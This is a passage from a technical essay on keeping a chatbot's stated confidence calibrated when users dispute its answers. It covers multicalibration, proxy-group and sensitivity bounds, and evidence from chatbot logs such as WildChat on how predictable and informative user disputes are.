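| Signal | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
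| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The objection appeared to improve calibration when measured by stated confidence, but made it much worse when measured by likelihood. The apparent improvement is misleading because stated confidence was still about 30 points below accuracy. Tran found that the two signals disagreed in other models too, although the exact pattern in the table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

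Recalibration can still start from any of the four signals, but this result affects which one to choose. Simple rescaling can remove a calibration error, but it can't restore the information lost when a signal no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. In this test, P(True) would be the best starting point after the objection.

The probe result is also less damaging to MTCal than it may appear, because Tran deliberately froze the probe after the first turn, while MTCal trains its probe on later turns. The comparison suggests that we shouldn't expect a correction fitted before any dispute to work afterwards.

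### A correction that comes after the first answer

Recalibrating after a dispute does not help someone who has already acted on the first answer. In the example, users never dispute 60 of the 100 wrong answers. The people who read those answers saw 90% confidence and receive no correction, because the system corrects an answer only when a user who doubts it objects.

Some people who disagree may also leave without saying so. Huang found that real users were slightly more likely to end the conversation after the assistant contradicted them than after it endorsed their view. A system that waits for an explicit dispute can't distinguish users who silently disagree from satisfied ones.

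The timing is less of a problem for the decision to keep or revise an answer, because that decision comes up only after the user objects. A designer can also combine the two approaches by using the input to correct the confidence given before the dispute, and the information added by the dispute to correct the confidence given after it.

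## What can be guaranteed when disputes cannot be predicted

Even a good predictor of disputes will usually leave some error on the answers that users later dispute. The last of the four options is to accept that error and prove a limit on its size. A designer first has to separate the error that better use of the input could remove from the rest.

### Splitting the error at each confidence level

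The split of the total error on disputed answers into a weighted error and a covariance also holds at each confidence level, which is where calibration applies. The derivation is elementary algebra, not a published theorem. Among cases with the same input, the definition of covariance gives

E[C × Y | X] = e(X) × P(Y = 1 | X) + Cov(C, Y | X).

The confidence doesn't vary once the input is known, so E[C × f(X) | X] = e(X) × f(X). Subtracting this from the first line and averaging over all inputs with confidence v gives

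E[C(Y − f) | f = v] = E[e(X)(Y − f) | f = v] + E[Cov(C, Y | X) | f = v].

As before, multicalibration with e(X) as a weight removes the first term, but no function of the input can remove the second. The second term measures how well users identify wrong answers among cases with the same input, and is negative when they do better than chance. A different confidence function would sort the answers into different levels, but the average of the second term over all levels would stay the same.

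Wu and colleagues show that defining groups through the outcome as well as the input doesn't reliably solve this problem. The true probability P(Y = 1 | X) is always multicalibrated when groups depend only on the input, but a multicalibrated predictor may not exist when they also depend on the outcome. In their example, the group weight is Y itself, and only a predictor that always outputs the true outcome can be multicalibrated.

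Disputes cause the same difficulty. In the example of 1,000 answers that the system can't tell apart, ordinary calibration requires a confidence of 90% and calibration on the disputed answers requires 31%. The same conflict arises at any confidence level that contains both right and wrong answers if users dispute the wrong ones more often, because the disputed answers are then less accurate than the level as a whole. In that case, only a system that could already separate right answers from wrong ones could be calibrated on both the disputed answers and all answers.

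### Questions with a settled answer

For factual questions, the second term is always zero. "Sydney" is the wrong capital of Australia whoever reads it, so Y can't vary once X is known. Ignorability then holds trivially, but only a rule that detects the errors could compute the true propensity. If the 1,000 answers are all factual, for instance, that propensity is 2% for every right answer and 40% for every wrong one, and the first term is

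(900 × 0.02 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.4 × 0.9) / 1,000 = −0.034.

The whole 59-point error is now in the first term, but the designer still can't remove it.

It is therefore better to write the split with ê(X), the best predictor of disputes that the system can actually compute:

E[C(Y − f) | f = v] = E[ê(X)(Y − f) | f = v] + E[(C − ê(X))(Y − f) | f = v].

This holds for any ê, because the formula only adds and subtracts the same quantity. If ê has the lowest squared error in a rich enough class, then the unpredicted part of disputes, C − ê, is uncorrelated with the confidence and with every other function in the class. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of the correlated function to ê would predict disputes better. The overall second term therefore again doesn't depend on the confidence. It equals E[(C − ê)Y], the link between correctness and the disputes that no available rule predicts. In the example,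 ê is 5.8% for every answer, the first term is zero and the second is −0.034.

An experiment that Alur and colleagues analysed suggests that people's judgements often contain information that the available rules miss. Subjects looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Alur and colleagues trained a predictor on 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, so that no shallow decision tree could substantially improve on it within any of its confidence levels. The predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best of the four cohorts of subjects. Yet every cohort's guesses still carried information about success at each confidence level that occurred in the test. However, an experimenter asked for these guesses, and users who volunteer an objection may be better or worse judges.

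### The flagged answers after the disputes

In the earlier example, all 1,000 answers started at 80% confidence, and patching moved the 200 flagged answers to 65% and the others to 83.75%. Suppose users then dispute 80 of the flagged answers and 40 of the others.

| | Answers | Disputed | Disputed and right | Accuracy when disputed | Confidence after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 65% |
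| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 26 | 65% | 83.75% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 120 | 66 | 55% | 80% |

The patches lowered confidence on the disputed answers from 80% to an average of (80 × 0.65 + 40 × 0.8375) / 120 = 71.25%. This reduced the overconfidence from 25 points to 16.25, or by about a third.

The dispute propensity is 40% for flagged answers and 5% for the rest. Before the patches, the first term of the split was −0.0105 and the second was −0.0195. Dividing by the 12% dispute rate gives magnitudes of 8.75 and 16.25 points. The patches eliminated the first term at both confidence levels and left the second unchanged.

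The flag predicts disputes fairly well, covering a fifth of the answers and two-thirds of the disputes. The correction still falls short because users distinguish right answers from wrong ones within each group, and the flag doesn't separate them. If users had disputed answers at random within each group, a correction using the same flag would have closed the whole gap.

A dispute is useful because it can reveal error that the designer couldn't remove in advance. Alur and colleagues prove that, within a pool of answers that no rule in a given class can separate, a simple regression on a person's judgement has a squared error at least 4 × Cov(Y, judgement)² lower than that of any rule in the class, apart from a tolerance of 2α. Among the flagged answers, the covariance between dispute and correctness is −0.06, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.0144, less the tolerance. Recalibrating after the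 reply reduces the squared error by 0.0150, from 0.2275 to 0.2125.

### Bounds from proxy groups

A designer may need to limit the remaining error without checking any disputed answers. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for attributes such as race and sex, which hospitals and lenders often can't record or use. The paper assumes that one dataset contains inputs and outcomes, another contains inputs and group membership, and none contains all three. A developer uses the second dataset to train a proxy ĝ that guesses group membership from the input. The developer only needs to know the proxy's err(ĝ), the share of cases it misclassifies.

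The setting suits disputes because an operator may have a set of marked answers from one source and logs of users' replies from another, without having marked the answers in the logs.

Their Lemma 4.1 bounds the bias on the true group g by the bias on the proxy plus a penalty:

| E[g(f − Y)] | ≤ | E[ĝ(f − Y)] | + F, where F = min( err(ĝ), √(MSE × err(ĝ)) ),

and MSE is the mean squared error of the confidence. The same penalty works for calibration error. The proof compares the two biases, which differ by E[(g − ĝ)(f − Y)]. The factor g − ĝ is zero except where the proxy is wrong, and f − Y is never larger than 1, so the difference is at most err(ĝ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the alternative with the square root, which is smaller when the confidence is more accurate than the proxy.

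Bharti and colleagues also show that multicalibrating on the proxy groups lowers the bound, as long as it brings the calibration error on every proxy group low enough and doesn't raise the squared error. They tested this on 2018 census data from about 200,000 Californians and on 127,118 chest X-rays. The table gives the largest bound over all groups when the model was a decision tree.

| Task | Withheld attribute | Bound before | Bound after |
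|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The proxies were accurate. On the X-rays, they misclassified the sex of only 2.7% of patients. The decision trees had also started out badly calibrated. A logistic regression and a neural network on the X-rays already had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and adjusting the models made a negligible difference.

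The bound is very weak for small groups because neither side of it is divided by the size of the group. A group with 5% of the population can't contribute more than 0.05 to this measure, even if the model is completely wrong about everyone in it. A headline bound of 0.13 therefore doesn't rule out any level of error for groups smaller than 13% of the population, although the lemma may give a tighter figure for a particular group.

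Disputed answers are usually a small group, which can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the completed example, the flag wrongly marks 120 answers that nobody disputed and misses 40 that somebody did, so its error is 0.16. After patching, the bias on the flagged group is zero and F is √(0.1544 × 0.16) = 0.157. Dividing F by the dispute rate of 0.12 gives a bound of 1.31. An average error can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound doesn't limit the true gap, which is 16.25 points.

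A rule that never flags anything would do better, because it misclassifies only the 120 disputed answers, which gives a bound of exactly 1. In general, a yes-or-no proxy improves on flagging nothing only if users dispute more than half of the answers it flags, which is hard to achieve when most users accept most answers. Replacing the flag with propensities of 40% and 5% lowers the bound to 0.96, which is still useless.

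The lemma guarantees an error of at most 10 points only if a proxy misclassifies no more than 12 of the 1,000 answers, of which users dispute 120.

### Why more data does not remove the need for assumptions

Simple counting gives a somewhat better guarantee than the lemma. Of the 200 flagged answers, 70 are wrong, so at least 10 of the 80 disputed ones must be right. Among the other answers, 130 are wrong and users dispute only 40, so all 40 could be wrong. The accuracy of the 120 disputed answers is therefore between 8% and 100%. Each group's accuracy and dispute rate alone can't narrow this range, because both extremes fit those figures. If users dispute a smaller share of a group than the share that is wrong, counting doesn't rule out that every disputed answer in that group is wrong.

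*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a better method or a larger sample would help in a closely related problem, prediction intervals. These are ranges meant to contain an outcome with a chosen probability. A doctor might tell patients that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points and be right for 95% of them, yet wrong for every patient under 25. Earlier work had shown that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 95% for each individual. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95% within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population.

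A crude way to achieve this is to make intervals that fail in at most 0.05 × δ of all cases. Even if every failure falls in one group of size δ, the failure rate there is then at most 5%. For groups the size of the disputed answers in the first example, 5.8%, the intervals would have to be right at least 99.71% of the time overall, which generally makes them very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can do essentially better.

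Their solution, like multicalibration's, is to require the guarantee only for a restricted class of groups. The intervals can then be useful if the class is simple enough for the sample size. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the class can pick out every possible subset. But the group of disputed answers belongs to such a class only if a simple function of the input describes it, and this section concerns the case where no such function does.

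Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a version for yes-or-no outcomes, which is closer to the case of answers that are right or wrong. Suppose every answer has a 90% chance of being right and no two inputs are identical. A method whose 95% confidence intervals for that chance are valid for every data distribution must produce intervals at least 0.75 wide on average, however large the sample. With factual questions, each answer is in fact either certainly right or certainly wrong. The data can't distinguish a 90% chance for every answer from a mix in which 90% of answers are certainly right and 10% certainly wrong, so the intervals have to allow for both.

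This result does not apply to calibration, because calibration guarantees only an average over a pool of answers. It therefore guarantees nothing about a part of the pool that somebody else selects. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews attempts to find weaker guarantees that are achievable, and notes that the impossibility results still stand.

### Assuming a limit on the dispute ratio

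A designer who wants an informative bound therefore has to assume something about users. A convenient choice is a limit on the dispute ratio, R, which is how many times likelier users are to dispute a wrong answer than a right one among answers the system treats alike. Let d be the chance that users dispute a right answer, so that R × d is the chance for a wrong one. In a pool with calibrated confidence p, Bayes' rule gives

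accuracy when disputed = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × R × d) = p / (p + R(1 − p)).

The result falls as R rises. If R lies between 1 and some limit G, then

p / (p + G(1 − p)) ≤ accuracy when disputed ≤ p.

The upper limit corresponds to users who dispute at random. The lower limit depends on G, as the table shows.

| Calibrated confidence | G = 2 | G = 5 | G = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
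| 80% | 67% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

The 31% is the accuracy in the first example, where users were 20 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a correct one. Across all confidence levels p, the largest possible gap between p and the lower limit is (√G − 1) / (√G + 1). That is 17 percentage points for G = 2, 38 for G = 5 and 63 for G = 20.

The dispute rate d cancels out of the formula, so this bound is as strong for rare disputes as for common ones. This is not true of the proxy bound or the other bounds that divide a tolerance by group size. However, the guarantee is only as good as the assumed G.

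The bound also gives a simple test for whether the system should change a disputed answer. The first answer remains more likely right than wrong as long as R is below p/(1 − p), which is 4 at 80% confidence, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A designer who is confident that users are less than nine times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one can let the system keep answers given with 90% confidence, without knowing R exactly.

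Careful calibration is still necessary, because the formula magnifies errors in p near the top of the scale. With G = 5, answers at 99% confidence should be right at least 95% of the time when users dispute them. If those answers are right only 97% of the time overall, the lower limit drops to 87%.

Multicalibration can also make a given G easier to justify. Suppose a designer assumes G = 3 in the flagged example.

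| Pool | Confidence | Actual dispute ratio | Lower limit with G = 3 | Accuracy when disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, before patching | 80% | 3.3 | 57% | 55% |
| Flagged, after patching | 65% | 1.9 | 38% | 50% |
| Not flagged, after patching | 83.75% | 2.8 | 63% | 65% |

Before the patches, the assumption is false and the true accuracy is below the supposed limit. After the patches, the assumption holds in both groups. The flagged answers were wrong more often and disputed more often, which accounted for part of the original ratio. Separating them from the other answers removes that part.

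The assumption that R is at least 1 can also fail. Users who share a misconception may dispute right answers more often than wrong ones, and disputed answers are then more accurate than the confidence implies. A cautious designer can let R range from 1/G to G, which raises the upper limit on the accuracy of disputed answers from p to Gp / (Gp + 1 − p). For 90% confidence and G = 2, the range becomes 82% to 95%.

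### The same idea in studies of hidden causes

Statisticians have long used assumptions of this kind in medicine, under the name sensitivity analysis. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, trace the first formal example to Cornfield and colleagues in 1959. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed implausible.

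Hidden causes can badly mislead researchers. Zhao and colleagues describe a 1990 review that found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in food lower the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial reported 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The most likely explanation is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

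Their paper uses the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. It limits how far selection can depend on the outcome once the input is known. Applied to disputes, with Λ as the limit, the condition is

1/Λ ≤ (odds of a dispute given X and Y) / (odds of a dispute given X) ≤ Λ.

Setting Λ = 1 recovers ignorability, and an infinite Λ allows any pattern. The designer doesn't have to name the hidden factor, such as the user's profession or a document on the user's desk, because any influence it has on the error must appear as a dependence on Y.

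This limit, Λ, differs from the dispute ratio G because it compares wrong and right answers each with the whole pool rather than with each other. In the first example, the odds of a dispute are 0.667 for wrong answers and 0.062 for all answers, so Λ has to be at least 10.8, while G is 20.

Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, prove a lemma that gives a bound much like the one above under the model, whose limit they write as Γ. Applied to disputes, the lemma implies that the share of wrong answers among disputed cases is at most Γ times the share among undisputed cases with the same input. If 5% of undisputed answers are wrong and Γ is 3, at most 15% of disputed answers are wrong.

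They use the lemma to build prediction intervals for how a treatment would affect one person. In simulations with hidden factors of known strength, up to Γ = 5, intervals that were built for the correct strength contained the true outcome at least as often as guaranteed. Intervals built without accounting for the hidden factor contained it less often than guaranteed.

Jin and colleagues also report a Γ-value for each person, which is the strength of the weakest hidden factor that could explain away the apparent effect. In data on a programme meant to change students' attitudes to learning, only 7.2% of students had a Γ-value above 2. A hidden factor of moderate strength could have accounted for the apparent benefit to nearly all the others. For disputes, the equivalent is the threshold p/(1 − p), the smallest ratio at which a dispute would make the first answer no better than a coin toss.

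*Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) takes a similar approach to studies whose participants aren't typical of the population. It bounds the bias using simple expressions in a few assumed quantities, and shows how to calculate how large those quantities would have to be for selection bias alone to explain a result. Disputes also create a selection problem, because users choose which answers enter the group.

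None of these methods shows which value of Λ, Γ or G is correct. In the missing-data problems that Zhao and colleagues study, the data can't show this either, because nobody observes the outcomes of the people who drop out. A chatbot's operator, however, can check a sample of disputed answers and use the results to estimate the ratio instead of assuming it.

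## How well disputes can be predicted from the question and answer

A sample of checked disputes can supply the dispute ratio, but it doesn't show which answers users will dispute next. Correcting confidence in advance works only if disputes can be predicted from the question and answer. Most of the evidence on such predictions concerns related reactions, such as dissatisfaction. One older study compared predictions made with and without the user's reply.

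### With and without the user's reply

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes JUICER, a method for improving chatbots from users' feedback. While building it, the researchers trained a small language model to classify each chatbot reply as satisfactory or not. They compared a version that saw only the conversation and the reply with one that also saw the user's next message.

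They tested both versions on two datasets. FITS contains about 39,000 replies from chatbots that could search the internet. Crowdworkers marked every reply as good or bad and, after each bad one, explained in their next message what was wrong. DEMO contains 923 replies from the public deployment of the chatbot BlenderBot 3, whose users didn't have to explain anything. The classifier was not trained on DEMO.

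| Test | Without the next message | With the next message |
|---|---|---|
| FITS, balanced accuracy | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| FITS on new topics, balanced accuracy | 71.5% | 96.7% |
| DEMO, balanced accuracy | 56.6% | 59.7% |
| DEMO, balanced F1 | 64.77 | 71.24 |

Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on good replies and accuracy on bad ones, so guessing scores 50%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.

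The 95% figure is weak evidence about ordinary users, because every bad reply in FITS drew a written explanation and the classifier only had to recognise a complaint. The 75% figure is more relevant to disputes for the same reason, since predicting a bad rating in FITS meant predicting a complaint. But the crowdworkers had instructions to complain, and about half of the replies in the training sample were bad. Current models make fewer and subtler mistakes. On DEMO, the classifier that did not see the next message did little better than chance, although some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar data.

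### Reactions in chatbot logs

Newer work uses far larger collections of real conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 user replies to assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their logs, and ShareChat, which collects conversations that users posted publicly. A language model classified the replies. Of those that engaged with a checkable answer, 28.7% either checked it, for instance by asking for a source, or challenged it by saying it was wrong or proposing an alternative. The challenges count as disputes, as do some of the checks, such as "are you sure?"

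They then predicted whether users would accept, check or challenge an answer in conversations held back from training. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer that drew a given reaction gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen answer that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Eleven features of the answer, such as hedges, links and refusals, gave 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation gave 0.59, and all the predictors together gave 0.62.

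An AUC of 0.62 is low. If the scores of disputed and undisputed answers follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 59%, close to the DEMO result. At an overall dispute rate of 10%, about two-thirds of answers would then have a predicted chance of dispute between 6% and 14%. With weights that vary so little, the correction would be nearly the same as ordinary calibration.

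Some features predict challenges well, but they are rare or inconsistent. Refusals roughly doubled the likelihood of a challenge relative to acceptance, but they made up only 0.6% of answers. Answers that expressed uncertainty were challenged less often in technical help and slightly more often when users were looking for information. A designer would therefore need groups that combine such features with topics.

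The predictors in this study didn't use the text itself or the user's reaction to the previous answer, which may be the most useful signal. Users challenged the next answer 10.1% of the time after accepting one and 34.6% of the time after challenging one. About three-quarters of this difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, which suggests that it mostly reflects some conversations being more contentious than others, though the previous reaction can help predict disputes whatever the cause.

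Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found a similar pattern in WildChat. The chance that a user would correct a misunderstanding or rephrase a request rose from 12% to 30% if the user had done so in their previous message. Many of these corrections are about what the user wanted, such as code in JavaScript instead of Python, rather than whether the answer was true.

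Earlier messages are part of the input, so cases where the user challenged the last answer can form a group. That doesn't help predict disputes over the first answer in a conversation, but records of the same user might. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes a way to shift predicted satisfaction scores to match a user's past average. An operator could similarly raise the predicted chance of dispute for a user who often objects.

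Models that read the full text may also do better. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 186,000 WildChat examples to predict the user's reaction from the conversation and the response alone. On 948 held-out cases, their model separated positive from negative reactions better than conventional models of response quality did. However, the test didn't measure how well the model separates complaints from neutral replies, because the researchers had removed replies with no clear feedback. A dispute predictor would mostly have to make that distinction, since 82% of follow-ups in their preliminary sample were neutral and 17% were negative.

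They also relabelled complaints about justified refusals, because they wanted to measure response quality. A designer who wants to predict disputes should count these complaints as disputes, even though the complaints are unjustified.

### What the topic gives away

Groups are easiest to define by topic, and Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports pushback rates for different topics. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude and used an automated classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics.

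This difference does little to help predict which conversations will contain pushback. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations. If the overall pushback rate for the rest is 15%, 1,000 guidance conversations would include 120 about relationships, 25 of them with pushback, and 880 others, 132 of them with pushback. Flagging every relationship conversation would catch 25 of the 157 cases, or 16%, and 95 of the 120 flagged conversations would contain no pushback. The flag's balanced accuracy would be about 52%.

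Weighting each area by its pushback rate changes the average error little. Suppose Claude's confidence were 10 points too high in relationship conversations and accurate everywhere else, and users pushed back at random within each area. The average error would be 1.2 points over all conversations and 1.6 points over those with pushback.

These rates are also per conversation, so the rate per answer is probably lower. Many requests for guidance, such as whether to leave a partner, have no answer that anyone could mark right or wrong.

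### Deciding what counts as a dispute

A predictor has to learn from labelled replies, and people don't fully agree on the labels. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user's messages throughout about a hundred conversations. Agreement between two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained any feedback and 0.60 on six finer categories. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback actually contained any.

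Labels also vary in what they cover. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used nine signs of dissatisfaction, including poor style and too little detail, and only one was factual error. A user who asks for a shorter answer may be dissatisfied with it but hasn't disputed it. Even with these definitions, kappa between GPT-4 and human experts was only 0.50. Biswas and Lin used a narrower definition and a newer model, and a human reviewer agreed with 92% of the model's challenge labels. They didn't measure how many challenges the model missed.

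Dissatisfaction is harder still to label because it may not appear in the text. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such a response. The researchers tried to identify these messages from four kinds of input, using ordinary classifiers and anomaly detectors, which look for messages unlike the rest.

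The table shows three of the twelve methods. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of the classifier's flags are correct as it flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

| Method | ChatGPT's response only | User's message only | Response and message | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, fine-tuned | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
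| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Anomaly detector with OpenAI embeddings | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

No method scored above 33.2%. For the best classifier, the user's message was barely more informative than the response before it. The differences are uncertain because each test set contained only about 44 dissatisfied messages, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data. Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. One user who asked for "5 more" uses for a brick had marked the previous list as dissatisfying, which a reader could not have inferred from those two words. Messages with very similar content also had different labels.

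A designer should predict disputes rather than dissatisfaction, because disputes are visible in the user's reply. This leaves out users who are unhappy but say nothing. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants judged 12% of their conversations without a follow-up message to be failures, and those conversations contain no reply to label.

A labeller that misses the same share of disputes everywhere does no harm to the method, because all the estimated propensities shrink by the same factor and their relative sizes don't change. False alarms spread at random make the weights more equal than they should be. Errors that depend on the input are the worst. For example, if a labeller detects blunt objections but misses polite ones, answers to polite users get too little weight.

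### Flags and probabilities

Suppose users dispute 10% of answers, and a classifier flags 75% of the disputed answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 75% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These rates give a balanced accuracy of 75%, which JUICER achieved on FITS without the next message, although other combinations would give the same figure. Of 1,000 answers, the classifier would flag 75 of the 100 that users dispute and 225 of the 900 that they don't, so only a quarter of the 300 flagged answers would be disputed.

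| Sensitivity and specificity | Answers flagged | Flagged and disputed | Disputes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.6% | 447 | 57 (13%) | 43 |
| 75% | 300 | 75 (25%) | 25 |
| 95% | 140 | 95 (68%) | 5 |

When used for yes-or-no predictions, the classifier in the middle row is wrong about 250 answers. A rule that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 100, so the flag can't improve the proxy-group bound. Specificity would have to rise to about 92% for users to dispute half of the flagged answers.

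This classifier is still useful for multicalibration, which requires the dispute propensity as a weight. Users dispute 25% of the flagged answers and 3.6% of the others, a sevenfold difference. A predictor that reported these two percentages would be perfectly calibrated, even though it could rarely predict with any certainty that a particular user would object.

The probabilities can help identify an error that does not show up in overall calibration. Suppose the system's confidence is 10 points too high on the 300 flagged answers and 4.3 points too low on the other 700, so that the errors cancel. Three-quarters of the disputes fall on flagged answers. If users dispute at random within each group, confidence on disputed answers is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 4.3 = 6.4 points too high, and multicalibration on the two groups removes that error. With the weaker 56.6% classifier and the same 10-point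 error on flagged answers, confidence on disputed answers is only about 2 points too high, which leaves little for multicalibration to correct.

### How good the probabilities must be

No single accuracy score marks the point at which a predictor becomes good enough. The requirement depends on how wrong the confidence is and how often users dispute answers. Let δ be the average distance between the predicted and true propensities, and D the share of answers that users dispute. Let m be the largest error in confidence for any kind of answer the system can distinguish. Suppose the errors average zero when weighted by the predicted propensities. Then, under ignorability,

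| average error on disputed answers | ≤ δ × m / D.

This is a simple refinement of the earlier bound for imperfect weights. The remaining error is the average of (e(X) − ê(X)) × (Y − f(X)), divided by D, where ê is the predicted propensity. For any fixed X, the average of Y − f(X) is at most m in absolute value.

The bound is 4 points if the predictions are off by 2 points on average (δ), confidence is never off by more than 20 points, and users dispute 10% of answers. That would be good enough for most purposes. If the designer instead ignored the 75% classifier and assigned every answer a 10% chance of dispute, the true propensities would be 25% and 3.6%, so δ would be about 9 points and the bound 18.

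Nobody can observe the true propensity of a single answer, so δ has to be judged indirectly. A designer can check that the predictions are calibrated, but if 10% of answers are disputed, predicting 10% for every answer would pass that test. The predictions should also match the dispute rate within each topic and confidence level where the errors in the system's confidence may differ. Errors in the propensities do no harm if they are unrelated to errors in the confidence.

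All these checks use only logs of users' replies, which can't test the assumption of ignorability behind the bound.

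## How much a dispute reveals about whether the answer is wrong

To test ignorability, a designer needs conversations with both recorded disputes and checked answers. If the assumption holds, then among answers that look alike to the system, users dispute right and wrong ones at the same rate, and the dispute ratio is 1. A higher ratio means that users' disputes add information. This ratio can't be calculated from most logs because, as Biswas and Lin point out, a transcript shows that a user challenged an answer, but not whether the challenge was justified.

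### Real disputes in WildChat

Huang's study of WildChat comes closest to measuring the ratio in real conversations. It mainly tested whether simulated users react like real ones, and the comparison by correctness wasn't part of the original plan.

Huang looked for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had asserted. A program ranked replies by their wording, and only the top 0.6% became candidates for challenges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then identified the replies that did take a side, without being shown the user's reaction. This left 855 challenges and 922 endorsements, each with responses from both a real and a simulated user.

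OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol labelled each reply as pushback or not and rated whether the assistant's position was correct. The simulated user was GPT-6 Luna, a related model that received the same conversation and wrote the user's next message. Claude Opus 5.5 re-rated the correctness of 150 of the challenges as a check.

| Who replied, and to what | Pushback if correct | Pushback if incorrect | Dispute ratio | Accuracy when disputed, at 90% confidence |
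|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, challenges | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 | 88% |
| Real users, endorsements | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 | 84% |
| Real users, challenges rated by Opus | 13.8% | 26.6% | 1.9 | 82% |
| Simulated users, challenges | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.3 | 80% |

The last column is only an illustration. It applies each ratio to a system with a calibrated confidence of 90%, but nobody knows how confident the assistants in these conversations were.

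On these figures, an objection from a real user is weak evidence of an error. The ratios are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of 0.9 to 1.7 for the first row, which includes 1, the value for no selectivity, and 1.1 to 2.6 for the second. The third row is based on only about 28 disputes, and its range is 1.0 to 3.8.

The true ratios could well be higher, because the two judges often disagreed about which positions were correct (a kappa of 0.52). Mislabelling mixes right answers with wrong ones and pulls the measured ratio towards 1. Suppose three-quarters of the answers are right, users dispute 10% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and the judge mislabels a fifth of each group. The measured rates would then be 11.5% and 21.4%, so a true ratio of 3 would be measured as 1.9. Missed disputes matter less. The pushback judge found only about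 45% of the disagreements in a public dataset, but the ratio stays the same if the judge misses the same share of disputes over right answers as over wrong ones.

The sample contains only clear challenges and endorsements, so it leaves out the ordinary case of a user who asks a question without taking a position. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back on only 8% to 10%. For challenges, "incorrect" often meant that an objection or refusal was unwarranted, not that the assistant had a fact wrong. The ratios also pool all topics and levels of confidence, so part of the selectivity they measure may have been predictable from the input.

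Among correct answers, users pushed back 2.7 times as often when the assistant had challenged their view as when it had endorsed it. Errors made pushback only 1.2 times as frequent after challenges and 1.7 times as frequent after endorsements. Disagreement with the user therefore predicted a dispute better than an error did. A system can detect from the input that it is contradicting the user, so this result favours correcting confidence in advance.

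### What the simulated users were doing

Luna was even more selective when the assistant had endorsed the user's claim. It disputed 16.2% of the endorsements rated correct and 58.1% of those rated incorrect, a ratio of 3.6, even though Luna was supposed to hold the claim that the assistant had endorsed. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it fails.

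Telling Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, reduced its pushback from 56.6% to 41.3% after endorsements of incorrect claims, but only from 53.7% to 52.0% after incorrect challenges.

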